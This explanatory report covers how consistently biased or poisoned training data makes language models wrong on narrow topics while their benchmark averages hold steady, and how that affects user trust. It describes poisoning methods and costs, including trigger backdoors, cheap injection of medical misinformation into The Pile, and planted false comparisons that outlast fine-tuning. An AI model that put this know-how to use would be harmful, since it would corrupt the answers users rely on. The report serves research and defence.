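# How consistently biased training data makes language models wrong on specific questions, and how users come to distrust them

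## What consistently biased training data is and how it lowers accuracy

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn most of their facts about the world from text. If a group of texts repeats the same falsehood, a model trained on them can learn it and give the same wrong answer whenever that subject comes up, while answering nearly everything else as well as it otherwise would. Most research on this problem falls under the study of data poisoning, a branch of computer security, although the false texts need not come from an attacker.

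The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing, and no attacker planted it. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s, in which digitisation joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports a similar guess by Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraud in journals. Decades later the phrase turned up in Iranian papers, apparently through a mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

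Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had absorbed the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently continued with the nonsense term, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think the most likely source is Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The test doesn't show what the models would tell a student who asks which microscope to use, because a snippet from the faulty paper is a strong hint.

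### How a model learns from text, and what retrieval adds

A language model predicts the next word in a text. Given the words so far, *c*, it assigns a probability *p*(*w* | *c*) to every word *w* that might follow. During training, a program runs through a huge body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce −log *p*(*w* | *c*). This number is smaller when the model gave the actual word a higher probability. (The units are tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words, and researchers measure training data in tokens.) Nothing in this procedure checks whether the text is true. Training on "The capital of France is Berlin" makes "Berlin" more probable after "The capital of France is", just as training on the correct sentence makes "Paris" more probable.

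Developers train language models in stages, starting with pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining as often the most demanding stage in both computing and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computation. Continued pretraining trains a finished model further on new text in the same way. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka treat it as a local update that shifts a narrow set of statements without changing the model's general command of language. Fine-tuning also builds on a pretrained model, but uses a smaller set of examples, usually instructions paired with answers. All three stages change the model's weights, so a falsehood learned at any of them can persist after the model no longer has access to the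 training text.

A chatbot with retrieval looks up web pages or documents while it answers and adds what it finds to the user's question, without changing the model's weights. This can also introduce false content. In November 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after its voice assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading online sources. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, classify that incident as a problem of source selection rather than false content in training. The difference matters for repair because an operator can block a bad page, but that doesn't remove a falsehood from the weights. The two problems look the same to a user, so a wrong answer from a chatbot that searches the web is not, by itself, evidence about its training data.

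### What counts as poisoned data

Security researchers define data poisoning as the work of an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term when an adversary inserts or modifies training samples, and it excludes inaccuracy that arises without an adversary. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, guidance from the software-security organisation OWASP, also defines poisoning as manipulation, but it lists unverified training data alongside malicious data as a source of biased or erroneous outputs.

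Poisoned data is better defined here as training text that teaches a model something false or harmful, whether by intent or neglect. The strict definition excludes the microscopy phrase, but a wrong answer is no better for the reader when the error is accidental. Intent still matters because an attacker can choose the subject and the number of copies, and can reword the texts when a filter starts to catch them.

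Deliberate poisoning often involves a trigger, a word or phrase that switches on a planted behaviour. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) gives the letters "cf" as an early example. The attacker adds them to some training examples and changes the answers to those examples. The trained model then behaves normally until "cf" appears in a prompt, which limits the harm to prompts that contain those letters.

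The false beliefs discussed here need no trigger in the user's input. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and anyone who asks an ordinary question about the capital of France can get the false answer. Fendley and colleagues use the term "identity trigger" for attacks that leave the user's input unchanged. "Belief" is a loose word for a program. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka use it to mean only which of two continuations, one true and one false, the model favors after a given prompt.

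False texts may also agree or disagree with one another. Suppose that 100 false texts discuss the capital of France. If all 100 name Berlin, they have a consistent bias, and Berlin is the injected answer, the particular wrong answer that the texts assert. If they name Berlin, Oslo, Lima and dozens of other cities at random, they are random error. Agreement matters, roughly, because it can change which answer is most common. If there were also 60 true texts, Paris would be the most common answer in the random case, but Berlin would be in the consistent one.

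The share of biased data in a corpus depends on whether it is measured against the whole corpus or only the documents about a particular question. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus of ten billion address a question, and 600 of them give the same wrong answer. Those 600 make up 0.000006% of the corpus but 60% of the documents on that question.

| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example |
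|---|---|---|
| Dose | False texts or statements about one target | 600 |
| Local share | False texts as a share of the texts about one question | 60% |
| Poisoning rate | False data as a share of a stated body of training data | 0.000006% of the corpus |

The same 600 documents are a tiny fraction of the corpus but a clear majority of the documents on their subject. A poisoning rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what data it is a share of. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu further trained a model on data that included 100 passages of misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires. These passages made up 1.76% of the 256,000 tokens, or about 4,500 tokens. In a pretraining corpus of a trillion tokens, they would be about one part in 220 million. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka test false shares from 10% to 100%, but their training set contains only statements about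 the facts under test. Their ratio is closer to a share of the data on one subject, so it would be a mistake to compare it with a percentage of the web.

### Why an average hides the damage

Some attackers who poison training data try to make the whole system useless, which is called an availability attack. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, spam messages are padded with long sequences of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on them flags more legitimate mail as spam. This damage usually shows up in standard performance measures. Targeted poisoning instead changes a small number of chosen answers, and subpopulation poisoning changes the answers for every case that shares some feature. Vassilev and colleagues describe these narrow attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

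Their account draws mainly on classifiers, which sort inputs into a few categories. Fendley and colleagues point out that attack categories designed for classifiers do not cover everything an attacker might want from generated text. Still, a chatbot that is wrong about one topic and right about the rest looks most like the subpopulation case. Fendley and colleagues also list "clean performance" among the measures of a poisoning attack. To avoid raising suspicion, the poisoned model should do as well as the original on everything outside the target, which keeps its average accuracy unchanged.

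A small calculation shows how little the average needs to move. Let users ask about 1,000 topics, all equally common, and let a model answer 95% of the questions on each correctly. Topic accuracy, the share of correct answers on one topic, is then 95% everywhere. Now poisoned data brings five topics down to 10%. The new average is

(995 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.10) / 1,000 = 0.94575,

or 94.575%. More generally, the average falls by the share of questions affected times the fall in accuracy on them, here 0.005 × 0.85 = 0.00425. Even if the model got every single question on the five topics wrong, the average would lose less than half a point.

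A user who asks about one of the five poisoned topics gets a wrong answer nine times in ten. A tester who asks one question per topic sees about four fewer correct answers in a thousand, which is less than the seven or so by which chance alone typically moves such a score. On 100,000 questions spread evenly over the topics, the model gave 5,000 wrong answers before the poisoning and gives 5,425 now. The five poisoned topics make up half a percent of the questions but account for 450 of the 5,425 errors.

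The average accuracy here depends on the assumption that all topics are equally common. The same damage would lower the average more if the topic made up a larger share of questions, and would barely change it if the topic were obscure. Individual users also don't spread their questions evenly across topics. A pharmacist whose work questions all fall within one of the five topics would get correct answers only about 10% of the time.

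Real models show the same pattern. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce medical errors, yet they matched uncorrupted models on the standard benchmarks for medical language models.

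Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an openly available model, on false statements about capitals and gave it 14,042 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that spans 57 subjects. It scored 4.39 points lower than before the extra training, but most of that drop can't be attributed to the falsehoods, because a matched control trained in the same way on true statements lost nearly as much. The model trained on falsehoods scored only 0.31 points lower than the control. The 95% interval for that difference runs from a loss of 0.855 points to a gain of 0.235, which includes the loss of 0.425 points calculated above.

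After the training on false capitals, accuracy fell in 49 subjects, including a 12-point drop in Global Facts. These figures compare the poisoned model with its own starting point, not with the truthful control, so they are weak evidence that the false statements caused the drops. They are still good evidence that an average can hide large losses in individual subjects.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a broader form of this problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Consistently biased data can create such a gap because a test detects damage only on the topics it covers, and that damage affects the score in proportion to the number of questions on those topics.

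### Trust, reliance and the two questions

Trust is what a user believes or reports about a system's reliability, and reliance is whether the user follows the system's answer. Researchers can ask about trust in a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they have to observe what users do.

How much people trust a chatbot doesn't always match how much they rely on it. A clerk with a low opinion of the office chatbot may still paste in its answer because the deadline is in ten minutes and no other source is available. A doctor may rate the same chatbot highly but look up every dosage because a mistake would be grave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes early evidence of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system's outputs without enough scrutiny. People with this habit may rely on an answer without ever considering how reliable it is.

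Consistent errors make it harder for users to trust a model the right amount. Someone who doubts an answer and asks again may get the same answer and take the repetition as confirmation. Someone who catches the error may generalize too far from it. In the example above, a user who stops using the model after nine wrong answers in ten loses a tool that is right 95% of the time on 995 other topics. Most users never ask about the five affected topics, so they have no reason to change their minds about the model.

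The remaining questions are how little consistently biased data is enough to make a model wrong about a topic, and when those errors lead users to distrust the model, either on that topic or as a whole.

Theory can explain why a model should learn errors that agree with one another, though it assumes data much tidier than any real corpus. The best evidence of cause and effect comes from training experiments, in which researchers add a known amount of biased data and compare the result with a matched control. These experiments don't measure how often such data occurs in real corpora. Studies of real corpora and public chatbots can help with that, but the cause of an error is hard to identify in them. Snoswell and colleagues, for example, had to infer the role of Common Crawl by comparing models, because OpenAI and many other developers do not disclose their training data in detail.

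To study users, an experimenter can script an assistant's mistakes, without poisoning any training data, and watch who notices them and who keeps following the assistant. Surveys and interviews record what people say about their trust in everyday life, but a respondent who reports a wrong answer can seldom tell whether it came from training data, a web page or a guess by the model. Tests of detection and repair show whether a countermeasure works on falsehoods that the testers planted or already knew about. They don't show how well it would work on a phrase like "vegetative electron microscopy" before anyone had noticed it.

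## Theory and small models: why consistent errors are learned

Training data often contains several answers to the same question. Training pushes a model to match how often each answer occurs, regardless of which is true. This alone is enough to predict roughly when a group of false texts should make the model favor a false answer.

### Frequency matching

Suppose that a context such as "The capital of France is" occurs many times in the training data. A fraction *f* of the texts continue with the same false answer and the rest continue with the true one. If the model gives the false answer probability *q*, its average loss on these texts is

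−*f* log *q* − (1 − *f*) log(1 − *q*).

The average loss is lowest when *q* = *f*. (Setting the derivative to zero gives *f*/*q* = (1 − *f*)/(1 − *q*), which only *q* = *f* satisfies.) If 60% of the texts are false, a model that gives the falsehood a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.673, using natural logarithms. A model that gives the truth a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 1.424, so further training would lower that probability. With any number of competing answers, the loss is lowest under frequency matching, which means that the model gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency.

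A model can't get a low loss by dropping the less common answers either. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of loss as a measure of coverage, because a model scores well only if it spreads its probability over as much of the real text as possible. If a model gave an answer zero probability, its loss would become infinite as soon as that answer appeared.

Real models only approximate this ideal. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of training data, but they give a simple reason to expect a rough one. If a model gave too much total probability to the outputs whose individual probabilities exceed some threshold, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would lower the loss, and if it gave them too little, scaling them up would. A model near the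 end of pretraining should have no such easy improvement left. The argument concerns the total above one threshold, so it doesn't guarantee a match on every question.

Their proofs assume error-free training data, and they note only briefly, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", that a model may replicate factual errors in the corpus. But the scaling argument applies to false texts as much as to true ones.

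*DYNAMICQA* (2024) makes a similar prediction for facts that change over time. If the corpus holds several values for one fact, several answers should compete in the model's output. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for this competition inside four small models. They wrote biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two biographies that differed in one fact, such as the person's university. They trained one copy of each model on all the biographies and another without the contradicting ones. These models compute their answers in successive stages called layers. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies grew steadily more certain of an answer through the middle layers. From layer 40, the copy trained without contradictions kept growing more certain, while the other became less certain as probability moved onto competing answers. The other three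 models showed the same pattern.

### Sixty false documents against forty true ones

Suppose 100 documents in a corpus of 10 million address a particular question. Forty give the right answer and 60 give a wrong one, so the false documents make up 0.0006% of the corpus. Suppose also that the documents are otherwise alike and that the model matches their frequencies exactly.

| | All 60 name the same wrong answer | The 60 spread evenly over 20 wrong answers |
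|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability of each wrong answer | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Most probable answer | The false one | The true one |
| False documents needed to overtake 40 true ones | 41 | 820 |

The falsehoods have a total probability of 0.6 in both columns. A chatbot that drew its answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities, would therefore be wrong 60% of the time whether or not the false documents agreed. Agreement matters when the chatbot always picks the most probable answer, which is called greedy decoding. It is then always wrong if the false documents agree and always right if they don't.

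If the errors spread evenly over *k* wrong answers, the truth remains the most probable answer as long as the local share of false documents is below *k*/(*k* + 1). That limit is 50% for one wrong answer and about 95% for 20.

This calculation does not depend on the size of the corpus, so adding billions of documents on other subjects would not change the predicted answer. In practice, a model might not learn the fact at all from so few mentions. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier experiments, reports that a model's accuracy on a fact depends heavily on how often the fact occurs in the pretraining corpus. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how the damage varies with the amount of biased data.

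The local share also explains why obscure questions should be easier to corrupt. Five documents that give the same false answer would outnumber four true ones, but they would be far outnumbered by the thousands of texts that give Einstein's birthday. Kalai and colleagues note that large models rarely make mistakes on facts mentioned that often.

Models also make mistakes about obscure facts even when the training data contains no false text. According to Kalai and colleagues' analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors tend to vary from one answer to the next because the model has no pattern to follow. When the researchers asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. A model that had learned one false date from many agreeing documents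 would give that date most of the time.

### What the example leaves out

The calculation weights all documents equally, but models learn better from some than from others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two contradictory sets of facts. They presented each set in five biographies, using one style for the first set and another for the second, and fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on the mixture. If only the number of documents mattered, the model would favor each style half the time. It gave a higher probability to the newspaper-style facts than to the novel-style ones in 63.9% of comparisons. It also favored newspaper style over social-media style in 60.7%, and correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5%.

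Li and colleagues suspected that a model favors the kinds of text that usually agree with the rest of its data. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers. When other texts supported both groups equally often, the model showed almost no preference between them on new disputed facts. When other texts supported one group nine times out of ten, the model favored that group on the new facts too, even though only one biography supported each side. The same nine-to-one treatment reversed the model's usual preference for newspapers over novels.

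*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) reports a related effect with random strings as source labels. In a first round of fine-tuning, statements with one label always agreed with the other training examples, while statements with another label never did. In a second round, the model learned more from new statements that carried the reliable label. The differences were small, and in one test the model did even better on statements with a label it had never seen, which the researchers could not explain.

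These effects could protect a model from falsehoods on disreputable pages. They could also mislead a model, since a source that agrees with everyone else on most subjects might carry extra weight on the one subject where it is wrong. Neither experiment tested that case directly.

Related knowledge might also help. Many texts that never state the capital of France still describe Paris as the seat of the French government, and these could count against the claim that the capital is Berlin. But models don't automatically draw such connections during training. *Language Model Behavior* reports that training on "A robin is a bird" did not make "Robins can fly" more probable.

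The wording of a question also affects which texts are relevant. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases in which four models gave an outdated answer even though they could give the newer one when prompted differently. Adding a date to the start of the prompt produced the newer answer in 61–81% of those cases. Giving each question a single local share is therefore a simplification, because a question worded like the false documents may produce the false answer more often than the same question worded like the true ones.

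Training after pretraining can change the probabilities a model has learned. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that such training reduces invented facts but worsens calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and actual frequencies. It may also make a model always give an answer that only a modest majority of its training documents support. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which a model was told to give one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and gave the 70% answer in all 200 attempts. The prompt supplied those odds, so the test doesn't directly show how models treat frequencies in training data. But if fine-tuning has the same effect on learned frequencies, a model trained on documents that favor a false answer 60:40 could give users that answer every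 time.

### Each problem once right and once wrong

A cleaner test requires a corpus in which true and false answers are equally common and only the relationship among the errors varies. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, built one from 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice with worked steps, once solved correctly and once incorrectly.

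In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. A step that should reduce 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 15 might give 2*x* + 11 instead, and the next problem would contain an unrelated error. In the other version, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. For example, every expansion of *a*(*b* + *c*) might give *ab* + *c* instead of *ab* + *ac*. Krestnikov calls these errors coherent, and they are a mathematical form of consistent bias. Krestnikov trained the main models from scratch, with between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

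The main measure is the aggregate share, the correct solution's part of the probability given to it and every wrong solution that the error generator could have written:

share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(falseᵢ)].

Each problem occurs twice in the training data, once with the correct solution and once with one particular error. The other possible errors never occur, so a model that exactly matched these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the time, however many errors are possible. A share above this baseline is therefore evidence that training favors correct solutions more than their frequency alone would explain.

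| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule | Same rule, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the share for correct solutions was nine points above the baseline when the errors were random. When the errors followed one coherent false rule, the share did not rise above the baseline at any model size. It ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, slightly below 50%, but Krestnikov does not read this as a preference for falsehood, because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When the right and wrong solutions to a problem had the same length, the shares were closer to 50%.

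The smaller models' low shares in the random condition are harder to interpret because small models assign some probability to wrong solutions they have never seen, and all of it lowers the aggregate share for the truth. In a related test with no false rule in the training data, a model with 3.5 million parameters assigned only 64.1% of the probability to the correct solution, while one with 86 million assigned it 99.7%. The smaller models may therefore have had a weak preference for the truth that the aggregate share did not show.

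Krestnikov repeated the comparison on a second mathematical corpus, in which each text gave either a right or a wrong solution. Models preferred truth over random errors from 12 million parameters, and the preference reached 59.4% at 86 million. Models with a newer design and 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters scored 54.5–56.8% against random errors, but 49.3–50.7% against errors that followed a coherent rule. Within this range, larger models were no better at filtering out the consistent error.

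### Why the pairwise test exaggerates the preference for truth

Earlier studies of contradictory training data usually compared the correct answer with one wrong answer and counted how often the correct one was more probable. In the example of the 60 false documents, when the errors are spread evenly over 20 answers, a model that merely copies the frequencies in its data gives the truth a probability of 0.4 and each wrong answer 0.03. The model would get a perfect score on this pairwise test, even though it gives the wrong answers a combined probability of 0.6.

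At 86 million parameters, the correct solution won 87.4% of Krestnikov's pairwise comparisons, but the aggregate share, which counts all the possible errors, was 59.0%. The pairwise result is 37.4 points above chance, about four times the nine points for the aggregate share.

In another experiment, which isolated this effect, Krestnikov replaced the single false rule with two, assigned at random to the problems. The correct solution's pairwise score rose from 47.0% to 79.1%, but its aggregate share hardly changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second false rule had reduced the probability of the first without raising that of the correct solution.

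The splitting of errors still matters to users. When Krestnikov had the models write out solutions by greedy decoding, those trained on random errors got more problems right at every size than those trained on coherent errors. At 12 million parameters, the models trained on random errors got 46.7% right and those trained on coherent errors got 31.7%, although the aggregate share at that size showed no preference for the truth. The correct answer can be the most likely one simply because the wrong answers split the remaining probability.

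### The failure of the compression explanation

The "compression artifact" in the title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov no longer presents as a measured mechanism. A model with a low prediction loss can compress text efficiently because it needs fewer bits to encode it. A correct rule of algebra is short and covers thousands of solutions. A coherent false rule can be just as short, whereas random errors have to be stored one by one. If training favored whatever took the fewest bits to store, models would resist random errors but not consistent ones.

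This account also predicts that a more complicated false rule loses more probability than a simple one. The test used false rules that added an offset from a fixed table to the first multiplication in a problem. The table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries, and a rule with a longer table took more space to store.

The prediction held only when the correct solution was compared with just the error that the corpus contained. In that comparison, its share at 86 million parameters rose from 55.6% with one table entry to 71.8% with 64. When the comparison included all the errors that the table could have produced, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% as the table grew. The models had failed to learn the longer tables and had spread their probability over several offsets, which inflated the correct solution's share in the first comparison, as it had in the pairwise test. These results don't prove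 that compression plays no part, but the experiments that seemed to support it didn't measure its effect.

The figure of 55.6% for the table with one entry is an exception. A rule that adds the same number every time is completely consistent, yet the correct solution held more than half the probability at every size, from 62.6% in the smallest model to 55.6% in the largest of the four. Unlike the coherent rules in the main experiment, this one corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. The result shows that models do not always absorb a consistent falsehood at its full frequency.

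Another result suggests that related knowledge may matter. When Krestnikov tied coherent errors to further tasks that depended on the answer, the smallest models' pairwise score for the correct solution rose from 47.2% to 70.9%. This is weaker evidence than the exception because the experiment has no aggregate share.

### When a model can predict the error

A further control kept the list of possible errors the same and changed only how each error was selected. In the random condition, the error was selected at random. In the learnable condition, the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determined which of ten offsets to add. The wrong answers still varied from problem to problem, but a model could learn to predict them from the question.

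At 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.9% against random errors, about five points above the baseline, but fell to 43.4%, about seven points below it, when the errors followed a learnable pattern. When the offset depended on two or three digits, which made the pattern harder to learn, the share was about 49%. With a formula that used all the numbers in the problem, which no model learned, the share was 54.8%. The difference between random and learnable errors persisted up to 3.08 billion parameters.

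A consistent bias can therefore produce many different wrong answers. Reference tables that doubled every drug dose would give a different wrong number for each drug, but all the errors would follow the same simple rule. Krestnikov's result suggests that training, which partly filters out random errors, would not filter out errors like these.

A share below 50% doesn't show that the model preferred the planted answer. Compared with only that answer, the correct solution still held 65.1% of the probability at 474 million parameters. The models may have become less confident in their arithmetic and spread the lost probability over other errors. The random and learnable corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have learned arithmetic equally well from both.

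### More errors than truths, and ordinary text

When false solutions outnumber true ones in the training data, models favor a coherent error on most problems. Models with 3.5 million parameters gave the false solution a higher probability than the true one on 72% of problems when it made up 60% of the data, and on 90% when it made up 80%. The pairwise test is fair here because there is only one false solution to compare.

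Random errors did much less damage. Krestnikov gave models with 86 million parameters one, two or four random errors for every correct solution, for baselines of 50%, 33.3% and 20%. The correct solution's share was 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%. Even with four errors, the correct solution would still have been the most probable answer if the errors had split the remaining 63.9% evenly, at about 16% each. The correct share also stayed well above the baseline when the comparison was restricted to solutions of equal length.

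To test whether the result carries over to ordinary language, Krestnikov altered the names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. One version used the same substitutions throughout, so "France" became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo". The other replaced each name with a random one of the same type. Krestnikov trained each model on an equal mix of original and altered text.

With consistent substitutions, the original paragraph was more probable in 45.9–48.7% of the test pairs, close to the 50% that frequency matching predicts. With random substitutions the figure was 69.5–71.5%, but this doesn't show a preference for the truth, because a typical paragraph contained eight names and so had an enormous number of possible false versions. A model that only matched frequencies would have rated the original more probable in nearly every pair. The consistent result is also weakened by a difference in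 length, since the altered paragraphs were about 28 characters longer on average and hardly any pairs had equal lengths. A test with equal lengths gave 52.4%, but it used only 25 paragraphs.

These findings all come from a preprint by a single author, who has withdrawn several claims made in its first version. Most of the models are tiny by current standards, and most of the text is mathematics generated by a program. The largest models were trained on less than half of their corpus, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. The contrast between random and coherent errors is the best-supported finding, since it appears in two mathematical corpora and two model designs. It is good evidence that training on text has no general tendency to remove a consistent falsehood, but it doesn't show how much false text would change a large chatbot's answers.

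### Common misconceptions as natural consistent errors

Larger models showed an early sign of the same problem on ordinary questions. People who hold a misconception tend to repeat the same wrong answer, so their writing is consistently biased even without coordination. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested GPT-3 and several other models of the time on 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of such misconceptions. The questions covered subjects including health, law, finance and politics. The best model was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for humans, and many of the false answers resembled popular misconceptions.

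The largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues point out that this would be expected if the models had learned the false answers from their training text, since larger models usually imitate text more closely. The pattern doesn't prove that explanation, because nobody controlled how many true and false answers the models had seen. The researchers also chose questions likely to produce mistakes, so 58% doesn't estimate the models' general accuracy.

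These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which later training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can train a model against a popular myth because they know about it. They are much less likely to know that 60 documents in a corpus of 10 million share the same wrong answer to an obscure question.

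## Pretraining experiments: how little false data is enough

Pretraining is so expensive that most research on poisoned language models has added the bad data at a later stage. A few groups have instead mixed a small amount of it into an otherwise ordinary pretraining corpus. Their experiments come closest to the case of 60 wrong documents in a corpus of 10 million, though the groups planted different things and measured the damage differently.

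### Vaccine misinformation in The Pile

Alber and colleagues' poisoned medical models matched clean ones on standard benchmarks. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their account of one attack, in which they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles, about 1,500 pages in all, which cost US$5 to generate.

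Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* gives the share of bad answers instead of the increase. Over 10% of the answers contained wrong information when 0.01% of the tokens were replaced, and over 7% were harmful when 0.001% were replaced. These figures are rounded and paraphrased, so they are weaker evidence than the quoted passage.

The two accounts leave the size of the effect uncertain. If the 4.8% is a difference in percentage points, an unpoisoned model would have given harmful answers a little over 2% of the time, and the poison roughly tripled that. If it is a relative increase, the unpoisoned model already gave harmful answers nearly 7% of the time, and the poison added about one more harmful answer per 300. Establishing a difference that small would take roughly 100,000 answers from each model, so the larger effect is more plausible.

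Few questions on a general medical test concern vaccines, so the damage would hardly show in the score. Alber and colleagues also built a screen that checks what a model writes against a graph of known medical relationships and doesn't depend on the model's exam results.

They also estimated what it would take to attack a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, which Meta trained on two trillion tokens. According to Kowatek, they calculated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles, which would cost less than US$100 to generate. That is 20 times as many articles for a corpus 20 times as large. They thus assumed that an attacker has to supply a constant percentage of the training data, which other researchers have since challenged.

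### Planted comparisons that outlasted later training

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the further training developers give a chatbot after pretraining removes falsehoods it has already learned. The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, a public corpus, and poisoned 0.1% of the data. Of their four attacks, only the one they call belief manipulation used no trigger.

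The poisoned data in that attack consisted of short dialogues in which a user asks for a comparison and an assistant gives the answer the researchers wanted to plant. Fifty of the comparisons were between rival products, such as Citroën and Renault cars, and the researchers picked the winner at random. The other fifty were factual, and the planted answer was always false, for instance that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant.

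For each comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write 50 questions, each with two opposite answers. They used 40 for training and ten for testing. They counted the attack as successful on a test question if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite. This pairwise test is fair because a comparison between two things has only one wrong answer. But it doesn't measure how often a user would see the planted answer, since a chatbot can write many sentences other than these two.

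The researchers then turned the models into chatbots by fine-tuning them on examples of helpful and safe conversation and then applying direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. After this training, the poisoned models still leaned toward the planted answers about both products and facts more than the unpoisoned models did. In one sample, the 7-billion-parameter model said that Texas is not larger than California, giving the area of Texas as 121,500 square miles and that of California as 126,500. The real figures are about 269,000 and 164,000.

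Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after this training, even if only a minority of answers stayed false. But the effect had to survive a change of format, because the poisoned dialogues imitated the layouts of five existing chatbots, none of which matched the layout the researchers used later.

The same later training erased another planted behavior. Models that had learned in pretraining to comply with harmful requests after a trigger ended up about as safe as the unpoisoned ones. This is probably because the later training included many examples of how to handle harmful requests, while few conversations in an ordinary fine-tuning set compare Mont Blanc with Everest. If so, a false claim about a narrow subject may survive because later training doesn't cover that subject.

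This experiment used a large amount of false data. One tenth of a percent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or about a million for each of the 100 comparisons if divided evenly. Alber and colleagues used about a million tokens for their whole attack on vaccines. With 40 training questions per comparison, each question had about 25,000 tokens, so these short dialogues were probably repeated hundreds of times. Ordinary text often gives the height of Everest but seldom compares it with Mont Blanc, so among texts that make the comparison directly, false ones probably far outnumbered true ones.

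The models were also trained on only about 5% of the full corpus. The unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, against 63% for a fully trained model of the same design. Poisoning did not significantly change the benchmark scores. A fully trained model would have learned from many more true statements about mountains and animals, so the same dialogues might have had less effect on it.

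Zhang and colleagues also found persistent effects at a rate of only 0.001%, but with a different attack, in which a trigger makes the model produce gibberish. They chose this attack for the tests at lower rates because it was their most potent. They tested the false comparisons only at 0.1%, so the lower figure doesn't apply to those comparisons.

### A fixed share or a fixed number

All of these models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage of poison was always the same amount. The experiment can't separate the effect of the poison's share of the data from that of the number of poisoned documents. In practice, developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker's job gets harder as models grow if it takes a fixed share, but not if a fixed number of documents is enough.

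Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the two separately. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They ran each setup three times with 100 poisoned documents, three times with 250 and three times with 500, for 72 models in all.

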